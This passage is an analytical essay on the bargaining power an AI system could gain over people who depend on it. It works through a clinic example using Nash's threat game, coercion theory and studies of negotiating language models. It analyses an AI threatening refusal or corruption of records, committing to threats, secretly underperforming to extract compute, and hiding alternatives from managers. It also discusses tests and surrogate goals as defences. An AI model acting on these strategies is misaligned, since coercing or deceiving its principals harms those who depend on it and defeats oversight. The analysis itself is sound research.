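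Meeting the condition only makes a good agreement possible. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, the AI gives people only what they need to keep supplying it, or what they would get if bargaining broke down, whichever is greater. This can be less than they had before AI, even if the AI depends on them completely. Competition among AI systems would help people get a larger share, but never more than 1 − θ if they can't impose costs.

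People's leverage also depends on who controls what the AI needs. If several identical groups can each supply it, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would get if cooperation broke down. Mohseni concludes that control over chips and data centers can give leverage to a small group without protecting anyone else.

The model's gloomy forecast depends on assumptions that it does not prove. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people, gain bargaining power, lose a smaller share of its output in a conflict, and be able to impose larger losses on people. But the AI might continue to depend on people if, for example, new tasks for them keep appearing. The model also assumes that only one side can use a resource at a time.

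If people lose both kinds of leverage, they can stay above their earlier level only if the AI cares about them. Let α (alpha) be the weight from 0 to 1 that it puts on people's welfare, with the remaining weight on its own goal. For an AI that is fully independent of people, Mohseni proves that α must be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b_h)

Here κ (kappa) is the AI's output per unit of resources, and b_h is people's welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the paper's units. If x_h is one fifth, the minimum is about 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. These numbers depend on how the model measures the two sides' welfare, but in any fixed units the minimum approaches 1 if κ keeps growing and people's needs do not shrink as fast. If AI made resources more productive for people as fast as its own capability grew, the minimum would stop rising.

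### Things that cannot bargain

A basic objection to the bargaining calculations is that people depend on many things that never obtain anything from them. The clinics would probably lose more from a year without electricity than from a year without their AI system, but their managers make no concessions to it. If people's dependence on such things does not give those things power, then a large withdrawal loss is not enough to show that an AI has power.

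The measure that Görlach and Motz (2024) propose in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* makes this objection precise. They measure a party's power by how much the outcome would change if that party wanted something else. They require that power be 0 if the party's preferences never affect the outcome and 1 if its preferences alone decide it.

Their main illustration, a game in which two people divide a cake, shows that a person can do well out of a situation without having power over it. There is a 90% chance that the first person gets the whole cake and the game ends. Otherwise, the second person proposes a division, and both get nothing if the first rejects it. The second person proposes to keep everything, and the first accepts because refusing would bring nothing either. The first person gets 90% of the cake on average but has a power of 0, since the result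 would be the same even if that person wanted to give all the cake away.

An earlier version of the work, *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (2023), defines a party's power in a two-party case as the average of two fractions. The first is how far the outcome has moved toward what that party wants, starting from what would happen if both parties had the other's preferences. The second is how far the other party has moved away from its own best outcome.

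Suppose the clinics' concession could be anything from 0 to 300 points, and the AI wants it to be as high as possible. At the equal-split concession of 100, the AI has made a third of its possible gain and the managers have taken a third of their possible loss, so the AI's power is one third. With the rival on standby, the concession is 10 and the AI's power is one thirtieth. These results depend on which outcomes the analyst treats as possible. If the range also included concessions by the AI of up to 100 points, the AI's power at the equal-split concession would be 200/400, or one half.

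Now suppose the system has no aims. It reads scans when it is working and stops only because of a fault. Nothing the managers could offer would make it resume, and it has no preferences they could change. By this measure its power is 0. The withdrawal loss is still 300 points, but it now measures how much the clinics would suffer from a failure. Backups, maintenance and a rival on standby would still be worth paying for, but a negotiating strategy would be pointless.

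Despite the objection, dependence still matters when the parties do have preferences. Görlach and Motz applied their measure to the European Union, using legislative decisions between 2009 and 2019. The European Parliament had more influence than either the Commission or the Council of Ministers. But the Commission and the Council usually wanted similar things, so each one's veto added little to the other's, and together they had far more influence than the Parliament. Their vetoes were more effective because the existing law, which stays in force if the institutions don't agree, suited them better. As in the Nash split, the side that loses less when there is no agreement has the advantage.

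This result also suggests how an analyst could underestimate the power of AI systems. If two systems with the same aims could each block a decision, changing the aims of only one might make no difference, so each would appear to have little power. The analyst would have to change the aims of both together to see their combined power.

### Aims and control

A developer can run copies of an AI system with different instructions or training and compare what happens, whereas changing a person's preferences is only a thought experiment. This would be a more direct test of whether the system's aims affect the outcome than asking it what it wants.

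Testing a person's influence by changing what they want requires large changes, because small ones may not affect the outcome. Görlach and Motz describe two people choosing a point on a line. The first wants 1, the second wants 2, and the outcome is 2.5 if they fail to agree. The first makes a single offer. The second will accept anything from 1.5 to 2.5, because those points are at least as close to 2 as the fallback is, so the first offers 1.5. If the first person wanted 1.1 instead of 1, the offer would still be 1.5, and a test using this small change would find no influence. But if the first person wanted 2, the offer would be 2. Their measure gives each person a power of one half.

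If the outcome does change with the instructions, evaluators still have to decide whose power the test has found. If a system demands more computing time because its supplier told it to, it is carrying out the supplier's aims, but if it does so against instructions, its own aims have to be considered separately. Training may also make a system consistently refuse certain requests without demanding anything in return. Nagel argues that a measure of power should include influence through anticipated reactions, where people adjust to what they expect another party to do. If managers stop sending the system a certain kind of scan because it always refuses them, its refusals have influenced the managers, and the people who trained the system may be responsible.

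When an AI is only a tool, Mohseni's model still applies, but the second party is the people who control the AI, and α is how much they care about everyone else. The supplier can then use the clinics' loss of 300 points in bargaining. If the supplier would lose fees worth 20 points by cutting the clinics off, an equal split gives it a concession of (300 − 20) / 2 = 140 points, most likely as a higher price. An intruder who took control of the system and had no fees to lose could obtain 150 points.

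A supplier with many customers may have more leverage over them together than over each one separately. One network like this would lose 300 points if it alone needed the rival, but four would lose 2,070 in total if they all needed it at once. If the supplier could cut off all four and would lose 80 points in fees, an equal split with the group would give it (2,070 − 80) / 2 = 995 points, or about 249 from each network instead of 140. The customers' dependence on the AI system gives the supplier a great deal of bargaining power, even though the system in this example has no aims or bargaining power of its own.

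## Modelling refusal as a threat

So far, the clinics' AI system has been able to disagree only by stopping work. A system with aims of its own, or a supplier acting through it, could choose whichever form of non-cooperation gets it the best deal and announce it in advance. The refusal then becomes a threat, an announced intention to refuse or do damage unless people meet a demand. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, uses a similar rule to label transcripts, counting disagreement or refusal as a threat only if the model pairs it with a threatened consequence.

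### Three models of the AI's conduct

Suppose the AI can slow its work, stop, or stop and corrupt the records if its talks with the managers fail. The slowdown would give the clinics 50 points a month for three months and 90 a month for the next five, after which normal service would resume. Over the year they would get 3 × 50 + 5 × 90 + 4 × 100 = 1,000 points. Ordering the rival would not help, because it would take three months to install and then do no better than the slowed AI. Measured by its own goals, the AI gets 100 points from normal work, 60 if it slows down, 0 if it stops, and −20 if it also spends computing time corrupting the records.

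| If talks fail, the AI | Clinics get | AI gets | Clinics' loss | AI's loss | Concession with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows its work | 1,000 | 60 | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Stops | 900 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops and damages records | 850 | −20 | 350 | 120 | 115 |

The simplest model assumes a fixed refusal policy. The analyst specifies that the system stops, and the loss is 300. This model is the best choice for measuring dependence because it requires no information about the AI's goals.

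In the second model, the AI does whatever serves its own goals, so the analyst has to estimate those goals. The AI's best action also depends on when it chooses. It does best by threatening damage if it commits before the talks, because that threat brings the largest concession, but by slowing its work if it chooses after the talks have failed.

The third model assumes the AI does whatever would leave people worst off, out of everything it could do. The value people would still get is their guaranteed value in Oberman's sense. The model requires only a list of the AI's abilities. If the AI could make the records useless to any rival, the loss is again 720 points.

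The most damaging thing an AI can do is not always its best threat, because carrying it out may also set back the AI's own goals. Suppose that ruining the records completely would set those goals back by 500 points. An equal split would then give the AI (720 − 500) / 2 = 110 points, less than the 115 it could get by threatening milder damage. The worst case is useful for deciding which abilities to remove from a system, but it is a poor prediction of what a system with its own goals would threaten.

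### Nash's threat game

In 1953 Nash published a version of his bargaining theory in which each side chooses what it will do if talks fail. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes this version in a study of compromise between agents who cannot communicate. The game has three stages:

1. Each side commits itself to an action that it will take if there is no agreement.
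2. The two actions determine the disagreement point.
3. The sides divide the gain from agreement by Nash's solution, treating that point as fixed.

The actions are in equilibrium if neither side could get a better deal by committing to a different action. Since the game ends in agreement, neither side has to carry out its action, and a side can gain from a threat even if carrying it out would do that side great harm.

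For the clinics, cooperation is worth 1,300 points in total, 1,200 to them and 100 to the AI. With an equal split of the gain, the AI ends up with

(1,300 + what the AI gets if talks fail − what the clinics get if talks fail) / 2

So the AI looks for the action that makes the difference between the last two figures most favorable to it. Threatening to damage the records gives it (1,300 − 20 − 850) / 2 = 215, which is its usual 100 plus a concession of 115. If it carried out the threat, the AI would lose 20 points more than if it simply stopped, and the clinics would lose 50 more. The threat therefore raises the concession by half the difference between those losses, or 15 points.

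Nash also derived this solution from a list of conditions, one of which is that a side never gets a better deal by having fewer actions to choose from. At the clinics, removing the system's ability to alter records would reduce the concession from 115 to 100.

Treutlein gives an example in which a threat leaves its target worse off than it would have been without bargaining. Two players would get 3 each if both did what was best for themselves. The second player has an action that would reduce its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. With that action as the threat, Nash's solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first 2.5.

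### Credibility and commitment

Once talks have failed, the AI gets 60 points by slowing its work, 0 by stopping and −20 by damaging the records. Unless it has committed to a threat in advance, only the threat to slow down is credible, and the concession falls to 80. The managers could ignore a threat of damage because the AI would have no reason to carry it out.

Even the 80 points depend on normal service ending when talks fail, for example because a contract has run out. If the system could carry on as before, it would get 100 points from doing so and only 60 from slowing down. The managers could then decline to negotiate and leave it running without conceding anything.

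To make a stronger threat credible, the AI would need a way to commit in advance to carrying it out. It might set up a program that corrupts the records automatically when the contract ends, or its training might have given it a fixed habit of doing whatever it has announced. Treutlein notes that Nash's game assumes this kind of commitment, and that the game may not suit bargaining between humans, who often can't commit credibly. Credible commitment might be easier for an AI system if people could inspect its code or see that it had behaved the same way in thousands of earlier disputes.

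Treutlein also objects that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so an opponent's committed threat should not be the starting point for dividing the gains. If the managers had already made clear that they would never give in, the AI would only hurt itself by committing to damage. But each side then has a reason to commit first. If both do so without knowing of the other's commitment, the clinics end up with 850 points and the AI with −20, the worst result in the table for both.

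An AI may also be unable to commit to restraint. Mohseni draws on the theory of war to argue that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weaker party may prefer to act while it still can. Suppose the rival's maker is about to close. The clinics would concede 100 points this year to keep the system from stopping, but 310 once the rival was gone. They could put little trust in a promise never to ask for more than 100, so the managers might do better to order the rival now, even if they are satisfied with the present terms.

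None of this changes the withdrawal loss. The clinics would lose 300 points if the system stopped, whether or not anyone believes it will stop.

### Repetition and reputation

An AI that bargains repeatedly may have reason to carry out a threat that would not be worth carrying out if it bargained only once. Suppose the managers negotiate with the system every year and concede 80 points because they believe it would only slow down. If talks fail one year and the system stops completely, it gives up the 60 points it would have had from slow work. If the managers then take its threats to stop seriously, they concede 100 points a year instead of 80, and it recovers its loss in three years. If the managers of three similar networks hear about it and each also concede 20 points more, it recovers the loss within a year. A widely used system therefore has more to gain from a reputation for carrying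 out its threats.

However, a real refusal also leads people to prepare. The clinics would install the rival during the year without the system, so they would lose only 120 points from another refusal the following year, and the concession would fall to 10. These are the same figures as with the standby arrangement. The system would have gained credibility but lost most of its leverage. The other networks might also put the rival on standby. Repetition can therefore change the withdrawal loss itself, while a reputation that leads nobody to prepare affects only how much the AI can get from that loss.

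The managers have a reputation to consider too. If they let the system stop instead of conceding 100 points, they lose 200 points more that year. If this ended the demands, they would be ahead after two more years.

### Human counter-threats

In Nash's game people choose a disagreement action as well. Suppose the managers could have the system's computing time cut elsewhere if talks failed, which would cost the AI 60 points and the clinics 20 in legal fees. This would reduce the concession by (60 − 20) / 2 = 20 points, whatever the AI threatened:

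| If talks fail, the AI | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slows its work | 80 | 60 |
| Stops | 100 | 80 |
| Stops and damages records | 115 | 95 |

If both sides can commit themselves, the managers threaten the penalty, the AI threatens damage, and the concession is 95. If the penalty applied only to damage, the AI would threaten to stop instead and get 100.

The managers' threat has the same weakness as the AI's. After a breakdown, imposing the penalty would lose them 20 points and gain them nothing, so the AI might not believe they would do it. They could solve this with a contract that imposes the penalty automatically. The clinics would then get only 880 points after a refusal, and the withdrawal loss would rise from 300 to 320. But the AI's loss would rise from 100 to 160, so the concession would fall from 100 to 80. If the managers can choose whether to impose the penalty, the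 withdrawal loss stays at 300, because their best response to a refusal is not to impose it.

Counter-threats may also make a conflict worse. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* notes that showing a capacity for harm could deter an opponent or provoke revenge. Several laboratory experiments found deterrence, but the overall evidence is mixed. These were studies of people, and an AI system might react differently.

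### Refusals that look like inability

An AI could also do less than it can and let people believe that it is doing its best. Suppose the system's work falls to 80 points a month. If the cause is a fault that will last three months, the managers should wait, and they will lose 60 points. If the system is holding back and will do so all year, they should order the rival at once, and they will lose 180:

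| The managers' plan | Loss if it is a three-month fault | Loss if the system holds back all year |
|---|---|---|
| Order the rival at once | 90 | 180 |
| Wait three months, then order it if nothing has improved | 60 | 210 |
| Wait all year | 60 | 240 |

If the managers can't tell whether the system has a fault or is deliberately holding back, their best plan is to wait three months, unless they think deliberate holding back is more likely. If they wait, the concealment loses them 30 points, or 60 if the system keeps producing plausible excuses and they never order the rival. This changes the withdrawal loss, so when the refusal policy includes concealment, the second maximum in the formula should cover only plans that depend on what the managers can observe.

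Hidden underperformance can bring concessions even though it is not a threat, since the AI announces nothing and makes no demand. Suppose the system does full work whenever the managers give it extra computing time, but only 80 points of work a month when they don't. They may conclude that it needs the extra time. If they expect the problem to last all year, they would give up as much as 180 points to solve it, and they would see this as part of running the system. The AI wouldn't need to commit itself to anything or convince anyone that it would carry out a threat.

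The managers could test whether the system is holding back by adding old scans whose diagnoses are known to its work, and varying what it could gain from a poor result while keeping the scans equally difficult. If it does worse only when it would gain from doing so, the cause is probably not inability. A system that recognizes the test scans could defeat this check by reading them correctly.

### Threats and declined offers

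A supplier that refuses to work without payment is not usually making a threat, although people may lose a great deal if it refuses. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for judging whether someone is worse or better off. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article began the modern debate, distinguished the statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from the moral baseline, which is what morality requires.

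Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to compare the proposal with whichever of these two courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Critics objected to making the answer depend on the recipient's preferences.

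*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier tells an addict that he will hand over the usual $20 dose only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. The addict would normally get the drug for money alone, so the supplier is threatening to withhold it. By the same reasoning, an AI system that already reads the clinics' scans makes a threat if it says it will continue only in return for more computing time. If the managers ask it to take on a new clinic and it sets the same condition, it is making an offer, because the new clinic is no worse off than before if they decline.

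The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the normal course of events was an unreliable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, describes his example of a merchant who raises prices, which leaves customers worse off than they were but is only a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead asks how people would have fared without the proposer's own contribution. On this view, withholding something can still be a threat if people depend on the proposer for it, need it, and face an exploitative demand.

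The choice of baseline affects how we classify the AI's options:

| Baseline | Clinics' points | The AI says it will stop (900) | The AI says it will damage records (850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service continues | 1,200 | Threat | Threat |
| The AI contributes nothing | 900 | Withheld benefit, unless the demand is exploitative | Threat |
| The AI or its supplier does what it owes | Depends on the contract | Threat if the contract is still running | Threat |

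Under Frankfurt's baseline, the distinction between withholding and threatening matches the distinction between refusal and damage. The withdrawal loss also reflects his first two conditions, dependence and need. It does not measure the third, exploitation, because deciding whether a demand is exploitative requires a judgement about fair terms.

Some philosophers hold that offers can coerce too. Kiener describes David Zimmerman's view that an offer coerces when the proposer has prevented the other person from being better off, for example by keeping someone from finding work elsewhere and then offering them a badly paid job. An AI system that hid the rival's existence from the managers would fit this description even if it only made offers. Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce whenever refusing it would lead to an unacceptable outcome, whoever was responsible for the situation. By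 that standard, any demand from a system that people can't do without might count as coercion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer holds that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. For managers who have resolved never to give in to threats, the classification determines which demands they may negotiate over. The withdrawal loss is 300 points in every case.

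### Evidence on the use of threats

The sociologist Linda Molm spent ten years running laboratory experiments on people who could both reward and punish one another. She wanted to extend exchange theory, which had dealt only with rewards, to cover coercion. The first phase compared the power to reward with the power to punish in equivalent situations, and the second built and tested a theory of coercion. In these terms, an AI that refuses to work withholds a reward, while one that damages records imposes a punishment.

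Molm (1997) reports in *The effects of coercion* that the two kinds of power had equal effects when people had only one of them. When people had both, they seldom punished, even if they were getting little from their partners and could have forced them to give more. Fear of losing what they already got, dependence on the partner, and norms of fairness held them back. Coercive power became more effective when Molm removed the risk of retaliation and people used it more.

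Fear of loss and dependence would restrain an AI only to the extent that it had something to lose. The clinics' system would lose 100 points by stopping. If that loss fell to zero, only norms of fairness would restrain the system, and these would depend on how its developers had trained it. Another experiment, in *The value of exchange*, found that a person had more power over a partner when that person's dealings with others were more valuable. This supports measuring the quality of people's alternatives as well as their number.

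Tests of language models are more recent. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of AI agents arrange meetings for their users. They told one agent in each pair to get its preferred time by persuasion, deception or coercion. The coercive agents had tools to pressure the other agent, such as filing a negative report. In ordinary negotiations, the first agent got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs.

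| Instruction | Got the preferred time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The first agent got its preferred time far more often through coercion than through ordinary negotiation, but many of the coercive talks broke down. If a failed negotiation counts as the worst result, coercion helped the first agent in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and hurt it in 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the breakdowns. The coercive negotiations were also limited to 8 turns instead of 12, so some might have ended in agreement with more time. In separate tests, where the target was an overseer deciding whether to approve a request, threats had smaller and less consistent effects than deception or persuasion.

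If threats to refuse worked equally well on the clinics, the managers would concede 100 points about 55% of the time and the system would stop about 45% of the time. The AI would average 0.55 × 200 = 110 points, slightly more than the 100 it gets from normal work. The clinics would lose an average of 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 300 = 190 points, mostly from breakdowns. This is only an illustration, because the agents in the experiment were competing over a meeting time and had instructions to coerce, which some ignored. Across all the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 threatened the other agent in fewer than 1% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 0.2%.

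Talks between language models can also fail when neither side can affect the disagreement point. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two copies of a small model negotiated how to divide road space between self-driving cars and cars with human drivers. If they did not agree within five rounds, a fixed formula divided the space. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10%, so an early agreement could always have left both better off. They still failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 trials. In every failure, one side had pushed or dismissed the other, and the other had responded by claiming more. This happened in only 2.7% of the trials that ended in agreement.

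### Surrogate goals

Because breakdowns can harm people much more than concessions, some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats harmless. One proposal is to give a surrogate goal to an AI agent that negotiates on people's behalf. This is an extra goal that the people don't share, so that other parties can threaten it instead of something the people care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business whose rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising. The owner instructs the agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the advertising. The rival is then as likely to get what it wants by threatening to burn the money, but if the agent refuses and the rival burns it, the business is unharmed.

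The rival must believe that the agent cares equally about the harmless threat and the original kind. Even then, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so the owner may also want the agent to give in slightly less often to the original kind. An advantage over refusing all threats is that the rival loses nothing and so has no reason to resist the arrangement.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model with a surrogate goal should give in to the first two equally often and ignore the third. They compared four methods:

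- a prompt that explained the goal
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step procedure was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models.

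These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In early trials some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to write prompts that produced more varied and sensible behavior. The experiments also didn't test whether an opponent would choose to threaten the surrogate goal.

The method fits threats of damage better than threats of refusal. If the clinics' system threatened to corrupt the records, the managers' negotiating agent could treat the system wasting its own computing time as equally bad. To replace a threat to stop, the system would have to keep working after the talks failed and give up 100 of its own points in some harmless way. The clinics would then lose nothing instead of 300 points, but they would still lose 300 if the system did stop.

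### The cost of computing threats

The three models of the AI's conduct differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. With a fixed refusal policy, the analyst solves an ordinary planning problem. The worst case is a zero-sum game. The analyst can still use backward induction, but has to solve a small game for each state in each month instead of picking the best action. For the clinics, with four states and 12 months, that makes 48 small games.

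Nash's threat game is no harder when value is transferable. The AI wants to maximize its own disagreement payoff minus the managers', and the managers want to minimize that difference, so here too their interests are directly opposed.

The difficulty grows when neither side can commit itself and each pursues its own goals. Finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game is as hard as any problem in a large class for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. Repeating the game adds to the work because each side's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. If the AI chooses among three actions each month and the managers choose between two, a year has 6¹² possible histories, or more than 2 billion.

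The game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman extended Nash's two-person solution to any number of players. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) explains their central quantity, a group's threat power, as the greatest amount by which the group can make its own total payoff exceed everyone else's, whatever the others do. For the clinics' system acting alone, with no penalty available to the managers, this is −20 − 850 = −870 points. *Hodge theoretic reward allocation for generalized cooperative games on graphs* (2021) lists five conditions that together lead to a single division of the gains. One is that everyone gets zero if no group has any threat power. The calculation requires the threat power of every group, so a network that relied on 20 AI systems would have 2²⁰, or about a million, contests to solve.

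Many bargaining games also have several equilibria. Suppose the managers and the AI simultaneously name a concession, and they reach a deal only if the managers offer at least what the AI demands. If both name 150 points, neither can do better by changing its number alone. The same is true if both name any other number from −100, where the AI would do as well by stopping, to 300, where the clinics would do as well with the rival. Nash proved that his threat game has only one solution for two players, but Treutlein suspects that this may not hold with more players. An analyst who predicts a single concession should therefore say which rule selected it. The analyst can report the ends of the range without choosing a rule, because they depend only on what each side would lose if the system stopped.
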